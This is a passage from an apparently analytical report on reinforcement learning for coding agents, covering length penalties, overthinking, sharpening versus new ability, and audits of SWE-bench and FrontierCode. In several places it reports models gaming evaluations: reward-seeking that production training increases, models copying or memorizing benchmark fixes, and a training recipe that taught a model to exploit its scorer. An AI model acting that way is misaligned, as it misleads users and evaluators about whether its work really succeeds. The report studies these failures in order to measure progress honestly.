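The shortest answers grew along with the longest, so the increase in average length wasn't due to a few extreme cases. Late in training, the model checked its results by a second method, for example by redoing an algebraic solution geometrically. The DAPO model still stopped at the first answer it found.

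This result is consistent with longer reasoning helping, but doesn't establish that it does. The experiment changed the credit assignment, and both length and accuracy increased. Better credit assignment could have improved the model's reasoning in ways that would also have helped at 4,000 tokens. Capping the FIPO model at DAPO's length would show how much of the gain depended on the extra tokens. According to The Decoder, it is an open question whether the method works on code.

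### Overthinking in software agents

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Alejandro Cuadron and colleagues, 2025) tests whether longer reasoning helps on software tasks, both by comparing rollouts on the same task and by changing reasoning effort. The researchers had a language model score 4,018 agent rollouts on SWE-bench Verified tasks for overthinking, meaning a preference for long internal reasoning over trying things out in the environment. An overthinking agent might plan many steps ahead without running a command, or conclude that it has fixed the bug without checking. Agents with higher overthinking scores tended to have lower solve rates.

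OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1% of the tasks at high reasoning effort and 21.0% at low effort. The team then ran the low-effort model twice on each task and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, which raised the solve rate to 27.3%. Choosing between the two at random would have solved about 21%. So of two attempts at the same task, the one with less overthinking was more likely to be correct, even though higher effort raised the solve rate overall.

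These results don't conflict. The effort setting changes how the model approaches every task, while differences between attempts at the same setting partly reflect how well each attempt is going. An agent that has misread the code may reason at length because it is stuck. The overthinking score also depends on whether the agent reasons instead of acting, not on how many tokens it uses, so a long rollout with many test runs could score low.

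The small gains from raising DeepSWE-Preview's token limit are weak evidence that longer reasoning doesn't help, because a higher limit doesn't make an agent reason more on tasks where it wasn't reaching the old limit.

### Charging for length

A length penalty is an intervention in the opposite direction, made during training. Cognition trained SWE-2 with the reward

R = S − λC

where S is 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it does not, C is its cost, and λ sets the price. If cost is simply length, the selection argument predicts when the penalty will make rollouts shorter. The covariance of length with this reward is

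covariance of length and success − λ × variance of length

and it is zero when λ equals the first covariance divided by the variance. That ratio is the slope of the straight line that best fits success against length. In the example with rollouts of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, it is 0.3 per 1,000 tokens. With a lower price, length still grows, because the longer rollouts earn back their cost. With a higher one it shrinks.

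If all the rollouts in a group get the same test result, success has no covariance with length, and any length penalty favours the shortest rollouts. This removes waste when they all pass, but teaches the model to give up sooner when they all fail. Groups of failures would otherwise have no effect on the weights, but with the penalty they could discourage exploration on hard tasks. Microsoft AI's penalty largely avoids this because it shrinks as the pass rate on the problem falls.

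Cognition trained all of the model's effort levels in one run, with a separate λ for each. It matched each λ to how much extra success the base model got for extra cost at that level. The aim was to improve the whole curve of performance against cost while keeping its shape.

The resulting model reached higher scores with much shorter rollouts. These figures are for Cognition's own benchmark, FrontierCode 1.1 Main.

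| | SWE-1.7 | SWE-2, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps per run | 127 | 53 |
| Median steps before the first real edit | 48 | 18 |

At medium effort, SWE-2 scored higher than SWE-1.7 while taking 58% fewer turns and costing 81% less. Users had complained that SWE-1.7 explored too much and overthought simple tasks. Cognition attributes most of the savings to SWE-2's better judgment about which parts of the code matter.

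The comparison shows that a capable agent can do without many of the turns that SWE-1.7 took, but it doesn't show that the penalty removed them. SWE-2 started from Kimi K3, a much stronger model than the one behind SWE-1.7. Kimi K3 scored 44.2% on this benchmark before Cognition trained it, already above the finished SWE-1.7's 42.0%. Cognition also tripled the number of training environments. Comparing SWE-2 with Kimi K3 removes the difference in base model, and the score still rose from 44.2% to 50.0%. So a model can keep improving under a cost penalty, although training without one might have raised the score further.

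SWE-2's effort levels suggest that longer work is worthwhile on complex tasks. The model averaged 80 steps at high effort and 98 at maximum. Cognition reports that at both levels it plans more, explores more of the code, checks more thoroughly and gets better results on these tasks, while medium effort is efficient on simpler ones. Training penalised effort differently at each level, so the levels differ in more than the amount of reasoning.

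Length penalties worked much worse for Arctic-SWE. Snowflake reports that on the full training data they raised the early peak, but the run then collapsed from 60.0% to 20.3% within 100 updates. The main runs used no length penalty. The model may have first saved tokens by cutting waste, such as rereading files, and then been able to save more only by skipping useful work or abandoning hard tasks. This is a guess, but it matches the incentive in groups where every rollout fails. It would also explain why a penalty can seem to help early in a run. The size of the penalty probably matters too, and Cognition chose its penalty sizes with unusual care.

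### What carries over to software

Much of the evidence on individual claims comes from mathematics, where a model answers in one response and gets no new information while it reasons. A coding agent can run a test that shows it was wrong, so an extra turn may help it recover in a way that extra thinking can't.

| Claim | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning gets longer during training | True of R1-Zero and FIPO | True of bug repair, false of Maco-RL's feature-building tasks |
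| On the same task, longer attempts succeed more often | False for both models in *Re²* | Untested for length itself, but attempts with less overthinking do better |
| The update favours longer attempts | True whenever length grows on fixed tasks, partly because of the loss formula | Also true whenever length grows on fixed tasks, but some teams use a loss without the length bias |
| More reasoning raises success | True in *s1*, by about two problems | True of o1's effort levels, with little gain from DeepSWE-Preview's higher token limits |

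The clearest gap is the lack of a test that controls how long a coding agent reasons at a given point in its training. A developer could take one checkpoint and give it three allowances of thinking tokens per turn, keeping the limit on turns the same. With four attempts at each of 500 tasks at each allowance, this would take 6,000 rollouts, about as many as 47 steps of the main Arctic-SWE run. Repeated attempts would add about one point of noise to each comparison, so a three-point effect would be visible. Repeating the test with the thinking allowance fixed and the turn limit varied would show whether the agent benefits from more thought or from more chances to look at the code and run it.

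## New abilities or more reliable use of old ones

A solve rate can rise because the model more reliably solves tasks it could already solve some of the time, which researchers call sharpening, or because it solves tasks it could not solve before in any reasonable number of attempts. The solve rate alone can't distinguish between the two. Ten tasks that go from a 20% to an 80% chance of success raise it as much as six tasks that go from never solved to always solved.

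### What "could not" means

Ordinary sampling gives every token some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts almost any model would eventually write a correct patch. To say that a model could not solve a task, one has to say in how many attempts. Even then, a run of failures only limits how high the model's chance of success can be. If k attempts all fail, the highest chance p that is still plausible, by the usual 5% standard, satisfies

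(1 − p)^k = 0.05

For the numbers of attempts in the studies below, this gives the following limits.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 2,048 | 0.15% |

So a model that fails a task eight times may well be able to solve it one time in five.

The length cap and the harness also affect which tasks a model can solve. A task whose correct solutions all exceed the cap is unsolvable until the developer raises the cap. The Nebius agent's starting model often wrote commands that the harness could not read. Learning to write readable commands would make many tasks newly solvable, but few people would call that a new ability to fix bugs.

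*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) describes a model that may have forgotten how to solve some problems during training, or only how to present an answer. With 320 attempts at each of 150 problems, the model solved 91 at step 50, but by step 275 it no longer solved 33 of those. Up to 2,048 new attempts at each of the 33 recovered none, although the same checkpoint solved all 33 comparison problems again within 64 attempts. These results suggest a lost ability, but in the original 320 attempts at step 275, the scorer could not extract an answer from any response to the 33 lost problems.

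### The claim that the starting model catches up

The dispute took shape around a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, which compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. According to Yang's summary in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the trained models had a higher pass@1, but the base models solved more problems once the number of attempts reached the hundreds. On two mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts, problems that only the trained model solved made up 0% to 1% of the total. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) say this pattern first appeared in the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO.

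An imaginary set of 100 tasks shows how one model can be better with a single attempt and worse with many.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on 50 tasks | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of success on 30 tasks | 2% | 0.2% |
| Chance of success on 20 tasks | 0% | 0% |
| Pass@1 | 30.6% | 45.1% |
| Pass@256 | 79.8% | 62.0% |

Training could plausibly do this. When each attempt has a 2% chance of success, most groups of eight attempts contain no success, so the update rarely reinforces whatever worked on those 30 tasks. Meanwhile, updates from the other 50 tasks keep changing the same weights. Yang cites later work that traces the lost problems to this cause.

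Wen and colleagues disagree with the conclusion and argue that the training does encourage correct reasoning. Pass@k is a weak test of correct reasoning when k is large, because it checks only the final answer. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Loose tests have a similar effect in software, although random guessing won't produce a working patch. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a wrong patch that the tests accept, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 attempts will do so. A comparison at large k can therefore favour whichever model varies its output more, even if its extra successes are only lucky guesses or wrong patches.

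### Which problems improve

A benchmark average does not show which questions a gain comes from. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) broke down by difficulty the scores of Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model, on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 as it trained on mathematics. He labelled a question hard if the model had failed it in all 32 attempts before training, and divided the rest evenly into medium and easy. The average solve rate before training was 3.8% on the medium questions and 22.7% on the easy ones.

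The overall curve rose in the usual way, but most of the rise came from the easiest questions, which the model went from solving in some attempts to solving in most. At the end, it still failed all 32 attempts at most of the hard questions. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the Bible verse in which those who already have are given more.

The pattern fits sharpening, but the hard questions may be within the model's reach and only slow to learn, like the supposedly unlearnable problems that Chakma and colleagues retested. Under the single-task formula for learning speed, p²(1 − p)², a question with a 22.7% solve rate improves about 23 times as fast as one with a 3.8% solve rate, and questions near zero barely improve for most of a run. The hard group is also small, because there are only 30 questions.

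*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tests for both gained and lost abilities, using 256 attempts at each mathematics problem. The model solved some problems that it had never solved before training, so ordinary reinforcement learning did extend what it could do. But it could no longer solve some others, and the total number of solvable problems could fall despite the gains. The model also lost some of its newly solved problems between the second and the twentieth pass through the training data. Comparing only the base model with the final checkpoint would therefore miss abilities that the model gained early and then lost.

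### Twenty models and their starting points

Yang's own study is the most careful attempt to divide up a gain in pass@1. It compares 20 published models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. Each model made eight attempts per problem on two main sets, 300 physics problems and the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, at several token limits. The study splits the change in pass@1 into three parts that add up exactly:

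- finishing, which is answering before the tokens run out
- reliability, which is being right once finished
- reach, which is solving problems that the base model finished eight times and got wrong every time

Reach needs a correction for luck. Suppose two identical copies of a model each have a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. The first copy has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts, and the second would then average 10% on a problem the first seemed unable to solve. Over many such problems, the second copy would appear to have gained 4.3 points of new ability. Yang therefore subtracts the reverse quantity, the base model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong all eight times. For two identical copies, the difference averages zero.

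Much of the apparent improvement in physics came from writing shorter answers. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more often accounted for 82% of the change. To see whether the base models knew how to solve these problems, Yang picked the ones where the trained model finished more often and scored higher, then let the base model write up to 64,000 tokens. On the problems picked at the 4,000-token limit, the base model's score rose from 44% to 80%, above the trained model's 68%. On those picked at 8,000 tokens, it rose from 38% to 59%, a little below the trained model's 65%.

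Sixteen of the 20 models were trained at limits where the base model already finished at least 93% of its answers. Reliability rose in all 16, adding an average of 3.2 points on physics, while finishing more answers added 0.2.

Reach averaged 0.3 points across all 20 models on physics, and it never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four sets of problems, which included two check sets. Yang also examined 144 cases of a physics problem that only the trained model had solved. In 121 of them, the checks gave these results:

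| Result of the check | Cases |
|---|---|
| The base model solved it in 56 more attempts | 87 |
| The win disappeared when both models tried again | 22 |
| The answers differed only in form | 9 |
| A real difference in physics | 3 |

The other 23 cases contained two real differences, which brought the total to five out of 144. In a further check, language-model readers looked for the decisive step in answers where the trained model was right and the base model wrong. They found 26 such steps. The base model had written each of them in some other attempt, but often failed to carry them through.

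This is strong evidence for sharpening in these models, but three features of the study limit how much reach it could find. All 20 models started from "thinking" models that already reasoned at length, so earlier training may have taught them much of what reinforcement learning could add. The main physics set leaves out problems that one reference model never solved, although 671 unfiltered problems gave a similar result, with reach of at most 1.8 points. The definition of reach also excludes problems that the base model never solved if it ran out of tokens at least once. Counting those as unsolved raises the reach of one model, ProRL v2, to 6.7 points, but it was trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens, so some of those points may again come from finishing.

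### Looking inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined the model's internal activity to address the dispute. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into thousands of separate features, many of which people can interpret. They trained a single autoencoder on the base model and all the training checkpoints together, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout the run.

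Reinforcement learning on mathematics substantially changed only about ten features in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The features it strengthened mostly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the symbols that enclose a formula. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

The gain in score also came mostly from layout. The team graded each answer twice, once strictly, requiring the answer to be in a set wrapper, and once leniently, ignoring the wrapper. A short training run raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the lenient score changed much less. Strengthening the same features in the untrained model raised its strict score to 19.2%.

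The team restarted training from an apparent plateau and ran it for another 2,000 steps. The lenient score, which counts correct answers however they are presented, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The model was now getting more answers right, so it had not stopped learning at the plateau. The size of the gain is uncertain. All the published scores are whole multiples of 1/120, which suggests a test of about 120 problems. In that case, the gain is 13 problems, or a little under two standard errors if the results are not paired by problem.

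The gain is in single attempts, so it isn't evidence of new ability either. Du and colleagues checked for new ability with a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They found 29 school-level mathematics problems that the base model got wrong at temperature 0 and the trained model got right. With 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. But this result was almost inevitable, because the base model already solved these problems 23.5% of the time on average. A problem that a model gets wrong once at temperature 0 isn't necessarily hard for it. The 29 problems show that the trained model became more reliable on problems the base model could already solve, but problems with a success rate near 0% would be a better test for new ability.

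### Training on hard problems alone

If easy problems supply most of the successes, they also have most of the influence on the weights. Leaving them out might help the model learn the hard ones. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first tested this on a toy problem, recognising handwritten digits. They trained a network on a dataset where some digits were common and others rare, then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for naming the right digit.

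Further training on common digits, or on an even mix, reduced pass@k. Training on the rare digits raised it at first, but it fell again as the network began to forget the common digits. A network that started GRPO with random weights showed no such decline, so the earlier training was responsible. The more uneven the original collection, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

Digit tasks are very different from software engineering. With only ten possible answers, a network that guesses at random is right at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time, so some of the lost pass@k may have been guesswork. However, Nguyen and colleagues report the same broad pattern in language models. Training on a mix of easy and hard reasoning problems improved performance on the easy ones but hardly improved it on the hard ones. Training on hard problems gave modest gains overall but most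 expanded the range of problems the model could solve, until it began to forget how to solve the easy ones.

Their explanation reconciles some of the earlier results. When the base model is already strong in a field, losses on problems it could already solve can hide the gains on hard ones. New successes show up in pass@k when the field is unfamiliar, because the model has few existing abilities to lose. The Manufactoria puzzles, which Sun and colleagues wrote in a new programming language, are an example.

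A developer may have to help the model get its first successes on hard problems. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-1.7B could not solve about 7% of 2,000 competition problems, and that guidance from a teacher made those problems usable for training. Such help may not give the model a skill it can use on other problems. In a small experiment, Yang trained an eight-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, supplying the physical set-up of each problem in one of five ways. The help changed how the model behaved in training, but Yang could not show that it improved results on new problems beyond what plain reinforcement learning achieved.

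### How much of this applies to software

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and physics, where a model answers in one response. Studies of code allow far fewer attempts per problem. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), the model Qwen3-8B practised on problems chosen for their relevance to the test, and its pass@8 on CodeElo, a set of competitive programming problems, rose from 28% to 43%. For bug repair, the Nebius agent's pass@10 rose from 43.0% to 58.4% during reinforcement learning.

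Both rises are too large to be noise, but neither shows whether training added new abilities or made the use of old ones more reliable. If the chance of solving a task goes from 3% to 30%, pass@10 rises from 26% to 97%, even though the model could already solve the task. The Nebius figures are consistent with reinforcement learning only making single attempts more reliable, since the agent's final pass@1 of 39.0% was below the 43.0% of tasks it had solved at least once in ten attempts before reinforcement learning began.

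The distinction is also less clear in software, because a repair takes many steps. In the earlier example, a repair needs thirty correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right half the time has about a one-in-a-billion chance of completing it, so it would almost certainly fail in any practical number of attempts. At 95% reliability per step, the chance is 21%. The model could already do every step, but the complete repair is new. By the end of training, LEGO-RL's model more consistently rereads files after editing them, which is the same kind of change. Reach could therefore be larger on bug repair than on mathematics, even if training teaches the model no new kind of step.

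A developer could test this on a modest scale. Giving the starting model 256 attempts at each of 50 hard tasks would take 12,800 rollouts, the same number as 100 steps of the main Arctic-SWE run. The developer would keep the tasks with no success, then give both the starting model and the trained model new attempts at them. The starting model needs new attempts too, because some of its failures will have been bad luck. The sandboxes should be sealed, the tests strict and the length cap high enough that few attempts reach it. The developer could then read the trained model's successful transcripts to see whether they contain any step that the starting model never took.

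### When the difference matters

Whether training gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably often doesn't matter to someone who wants a bug fixed. Raising the solve rate from 1% to 60% makes a useless tool useful, even if the model learned nothing new. At 1%, the model needs 92 attempts to match the 60% chance that the better-trained model has with one. The user would also have to work out which of the 92 patches is right, and new bugs rarely come with a test for checking them.

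The difference matters more to a developer deciding what to do next. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the starting model's pass@k at a large k is a rough ceiling for the trained model's pass@1. If the starting model's pass@256 was 70% and the trained model's pass@1 is 40%, the developer can expect more improvement from further training on similar tasks. If pass@1 is already 65%, most of the available improvement has been made. Much more improvement would then require a stronger starting model or a way to get first successes on the remaining tasks.

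## What a company's own training curve shows about ability

In a single training run, SWE-1.6's solve rate on Cognition's internal tasks rose from 52% to 68%. Most people who see such a curve will conclude that the model got better at software engineering. That conclusion needs six premises:

1. The rise is larger than the measurement error.
2. The patches that the scorer accepts really fix the bugs.
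3. The tasks stayed the same, and the model had not seen them or their solutions before.
4. The harness, length cap and sampling settings stayed the same.
5. The gain carries over to other tasks.
6. Passing tests is what users need.

### Sixteen points on an unknown number of tasks

ZenML's summary of the Cognition talk doesn't give the number of tasks. With one attempt at each of N tasks, the standard error of the rise is about 0.68 / √N.

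| Tasks | Standard error of the rise | The rise, in standard errors | Plausible true rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.7 points | 1.7 | −3 to 35 points |
| 100 | 6.8 points | 2.3 | 2 to 30 points |
| 500 | 3.1 points | 5.2 | 10 to 22 points |

The rise would equal two standard errors on a test set of about 73 tasks. An internal test set could be smaller, since the hardest part of FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark, has only 50. More attempts or a paired comparison would reduce the error, and a steady climb through ten checkpoints is better evidence than the two endpoints alone. But if Cognition picked the 68% as the highest of many scores, that score is probably partly luck. The rise is very likely real, though its size is uncertain.

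### The scorer, the tasks and the harness

Loose tests and looked-up fixes could in principle produce a rise this large, since Cursor's own model scored more than 20 points lower on SWE-bench Pro in a sealed environment. Even a smooth curve from unsealed sandboxes is therefore weak evidence for the second premise.

A model can also learn what graders tend to reward, without cheating in any obvious way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a measure of this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They found that production reinforcement learning increases it, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page. A reward-seeking model may still write good patches, but its solve rate is a poorer guide to what it will do for a user who has no tests to run.

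An advantage of private tasks is that their solutions are less likely than those of public tasks to be in the text the model learned from. But a company's test tasks probably resemble its training tasks, because the same people made both, so some of the gain may come from the model's familiarity with how the company writes tasks.

The harness matters less within one training run than in a comparison of two published scores. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, by Joobandi (2026) of Augment Code, compares four harnesses running Claude Opus 4.5 on the same 731 tasks. Scores ranged from 45.9% with SWE-agent to 51.8% with Auggie, Augment Code's own product. A developer who changed harnesses halfway through a run could therefore raise the score by about six points without the model learning anything.

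The same model in the same harness can get different scores from different testers. Joobandi measured 49.8% for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, while a list by Quesma (2026) gives 55.4%. Quesma had verified only one of the list's ten leading scores; the other nine were self-reported. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs SWE-bench Pro itself, using one simple harness for every model. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 did better in OpenAI's own harness than in the uniform one. A uniform harness makes models easier to compare, but may understate what each can do in its developer's own product.

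### SWE-1.6 on SWE-bench Pro

Cognition announced that the preview of SWE-1.6 scored "11% higher" than SWE-1.5 on SWE-bench Pro, meaning percentage points. AIgazine's *SWE-1.6 Preview Scores 51.7% on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a rise from 40.1% to 51.7%, or 11.6 points. A relative gain of 11% would have raised the score to only 44.5%. The chipmaker Cerebras, which runs the model for Cognition's customers, reports a score of 50.4% for the version released in April.

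With one attempt at each of the 731 tasks, a gain of 11.6 points is about 4.5 standard errors. Several other premises also look stronger here than for the internal curve. Cognition tested both models in the same harness, with the same prompt and settings as in its product, and checked that none of its training tasks came from the benchmark's repositories. Its staff read hundreds of transcripts and fixed faults such as graders running out of memory.

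Both models also started from the same pre-trained model, so the gain must come from the later training. But this gain is the difference between two finished models, and SWE-1.5 had already been through reinforcement learning of its own. The rise from 52% to 68% happened within one run, so measuring how much of it carried over to SWE-bench Pro would require the SWE-bench Pro score of the checkpoint that solved 52% of the internal tasks.

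Comparisons with rival models are less reliable. Cognition used OpenAI's figure of 56.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex, but its own staff got at most 54.0% when they ran the model in three harnesses.

Three months after the release, Pan and colleagues included SWE-1.6 in the results table for its successor.

| Benchmark | SWE-1.6 | Composer 2.5 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 58.3% | 71.6% | 74.5% | 84.4% |
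| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 39.7% | 76.0% | 81.0% | 86.9% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 9.4% | 25.6% | 24.5% | 46.5% |

SWE-1.6 scored about four fifths as high as Composer 2.5 on bug repair in several programming languages, half as high on terminal work and just over a third as high on FrontierCode. Cognition reported all of these SWE-1.6 scores, but it had little reason to make its old model look bad except to make the new one look better.

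The 9.4% is compatible with the gain on SWE-bench Pro. The table has no score for SWE-1.5, so it doesn't show how much SWE-1.6 improved, and a model that went from 3% to 9.4% would have tripled its score. The result does show that a model can solve half of one respected benchmark and less than a tenth of another, so a claim that a model is "better at software engineering" should specify the kind of task.

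### What FrontierCode asks for

FrontierCode measures whether a maintainer, someone who decides which changes enter a project, would merge a patch. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks from projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The Main set contains the 100 hardest tasks.

For each task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks as blockers those whose failure would stop a merge. A patch passes if it clears every blocker. Its score is the weighted sum of the criteria it meets, or zero if it fails any blocker, so the score for a set of tasks cannot exceed the pass rate. Pan and colleagues label their figures pass rates, while Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the Main figures as weighted scores. If Epoch is right, SWE-1.6's 9.4% is a score, and its pass rate was somewhat higher.

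Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others check that the patch changes only certain files, or that the model's own tests fail on the old code, as they should if they detect the bug. A language model judges style and readability. Another language model adapts the tests to the names the patch uses, so that a good patch isn't rejected over a function's name.

One FrontierCode task is to write a helper function that prints every warning in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the helper, but used it only for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The output is the same for now, but the warning would be split in two if someone later changed where the helper prints. The maintainer had made proper use of the helper a blocker for this reason. The patch would pass ordinary tests, and many users would accept it. A low score on FrontierCode therefore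 reflects failures to meet a particular maintainer's standards as well as failures to write working code.

Lu and colleagues claim that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, but elsewhere in the same post they make a different claim, that it has 81% fewer misclassifications of all kinds than other leading benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI lists FrontierCode results but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so they are not independent confirmation. Cognition also runs each model five times at every effort level and reports the best level, which slightly favours models with many levels.

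### Two audits of SWE-bench

Public benchmarks are open to inspection, and OpenAI found problems in both of the ones it audited in 2026, SWE-bench Verified in February and SWE-bench Pro in July. OpenAI tracks coding ability partly to make safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework, so a misleading score could affect those decisions as well as marketing.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
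|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Flawed tasks | about 82 | 200 according to agents and a researcher, 249 according to engineers |
| Share of the whole set | 16% | 27% to 34% |
| Best score before the audit | rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months | rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |

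OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the most common flaw was a test that requires a detail the issue doesn't mention. The tests for one task, from the Python code checker pylint, import a function called get_annotation. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another task, the original change fixed three bugs, but the description covers only one and the tests check all three.

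The audit looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed, so it was likely to catch tests that reject good patches but miss tests that accept wrong ones, which makes the 16% a minimum. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that 5% to 10% of the set was flawed.

If no honest attempt could pass those 82 tasks, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. But in archived results from Vals AI, a company that tests models, Claude Opus 5 scored between 90% and 100% in every band of difficulty, which works out to about 97% overall. One possible explanation is that some of the 82 tasks are hard to guess but not impossible. Another is that the model had memorized some of the fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it recalled a parameter from the release notes of a later version of Django. OpenAI also probed three models from three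 companies, and all three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and were stricter than the automated reviewers. The engineers named loose tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the automated reviewers. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post by someone who separately audited the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark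 because some models copied fixes from the project history.

These flaws could have hidden or exaggerated some of SWE-1.6's gain. If neither model could solve the broken 30% of tasks, the overall gain of 11.6 points was a gain of 16.6 points on the sound tasks. By the engineers' count, loose tests could have added at most 9.4 points to the overall gain, and only if SWE-1.5 failed every task with loose tests and SWE-1.6 passed them all. That is very unlikely, so loose tests alone probably don't explain the gain. Copied fixes might explain more of it, and the scores alone aren't enough to rule that out.

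### Passing the tests and getting merged

Even a sound test may not measure what a user wants. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined this experimentally in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches, almost all of which had passed the tests. The reviewers did not know who or what had written each patch.

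They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. This correction reduced the gap between the test pass rate and the merge rate from 35 percentage points to 24, with a standard error of 2.7. Even allowing for the reviewers' inconsistency, roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged. Some had poor style, but others broke other code or failed to fix the bug.

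METR doesn't conclude that the models can't produce mergeable work. The models had one attempt and couldn't revise it in response to the review, as a human contributor normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

METR also assumed that no patch that failed the tests deserved merging. It checked 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because METR looked for valid patches that had been rejected, while OpenAI looked for tests that would reject some correct patches. Such a test still gives the right result when the patch is wrong. The sample of 27 issues is also too small to rule out a rate of 15%.

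The meaning of a training curve depends on whether the share of accepted patches that could be merged changes during the run. These figures show the rise from 52% to 68% under three possibilities.

| Mergeable share of accepted patches | Mergeable patches at the start | At the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50% | 26% | 34% | 8 points |
| Falls from 50% to 40% | 26% | 27% | 1 point |
| Rises from 50% to 60% | 26% | 41% | 15 points |

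The solve rate is the same in all three rows. A reward that depends only on tests does not encourage mergeable code, so the second row is plausible. METR found weak signs of something similar across models released over about 15 months. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference largely disappeared when METR included only the best models of their time.

Agents may also need help from users. Success rates for OpenAI's own agents generally rose between January and July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. These successes are still useful, but a curve that includes them measures the combined performance of the agent and its supervisor.

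### When the curve is flat but the model improves

It is no safer to infer from a flat curve that ability has not improved. In METR's study, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, a difference well within the noise, but METR describes the change between them as mostly an improvement in code quality. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, the number of passing patches rose from 51 to 60 while the share that maintainers would merge hardly changed, so tracking only that share would have missed the improvement.

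SWE-1.6 is a second case. Cognition trained the released version afresh from the same pre-trained model. *Introducing SWE 1.6* (Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports about the same score on SWE-bench Pro as for the preview, though the published figures are 1.3 points lower. The released version looped far less, made more of its tool calls in parallel and interrupted users less often for permission. Cognition is again evaluating its own product, but a developer can count these behaviours in transcripts.

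A benchmark can also run out of tasks that would show a better model's improvement. A model that scored 80.9% on Verified without solving any of the 82 flawed tasks would have only about 14 sound tasks left to solve. OpenAI similarly asked whether the slow progress from 74.9% was due to the models' limits or to problems in the dataset.

### What a curve can establish, and what to publish with it

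An internal curve is much better evidence about the training recipe than about the model's ability. If the solve rate on a fixed set rises by much more than its margin of error, the model is learning something that earns credit from the scorer. If the rate then drops sharply under the same conditions, the run has broken. Comparing two recipes is also fairly safe, because a lenient scorer usually raises both solve rates. Choudhury and colleagues compared curves this way for training with and without their length penalty. The comparison is not safe when one recipe trains the model to exploit the scorer, as training with the original tests probably did in Arctic-SWE.

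To support a claim about ability, a company would have to publish more than the curve.

| Premise | What to publish |
|---|---|
| The rise exceeds the noise | Number of tasks, attempts per task, the standard error, and how the company chose the final checkpoint |
| Accepted patches are real fixes | How often the scorer accepts wrong patches and rejects right ones, and whether the sandboxes were sealed |
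| The tasks were fixed and unseen | Where the tasks came from, any changes to the set, and overlap with the training repositories |
| The conditions stayed the same | Harness, length cap and sampling settings at each point, with every restart marked |
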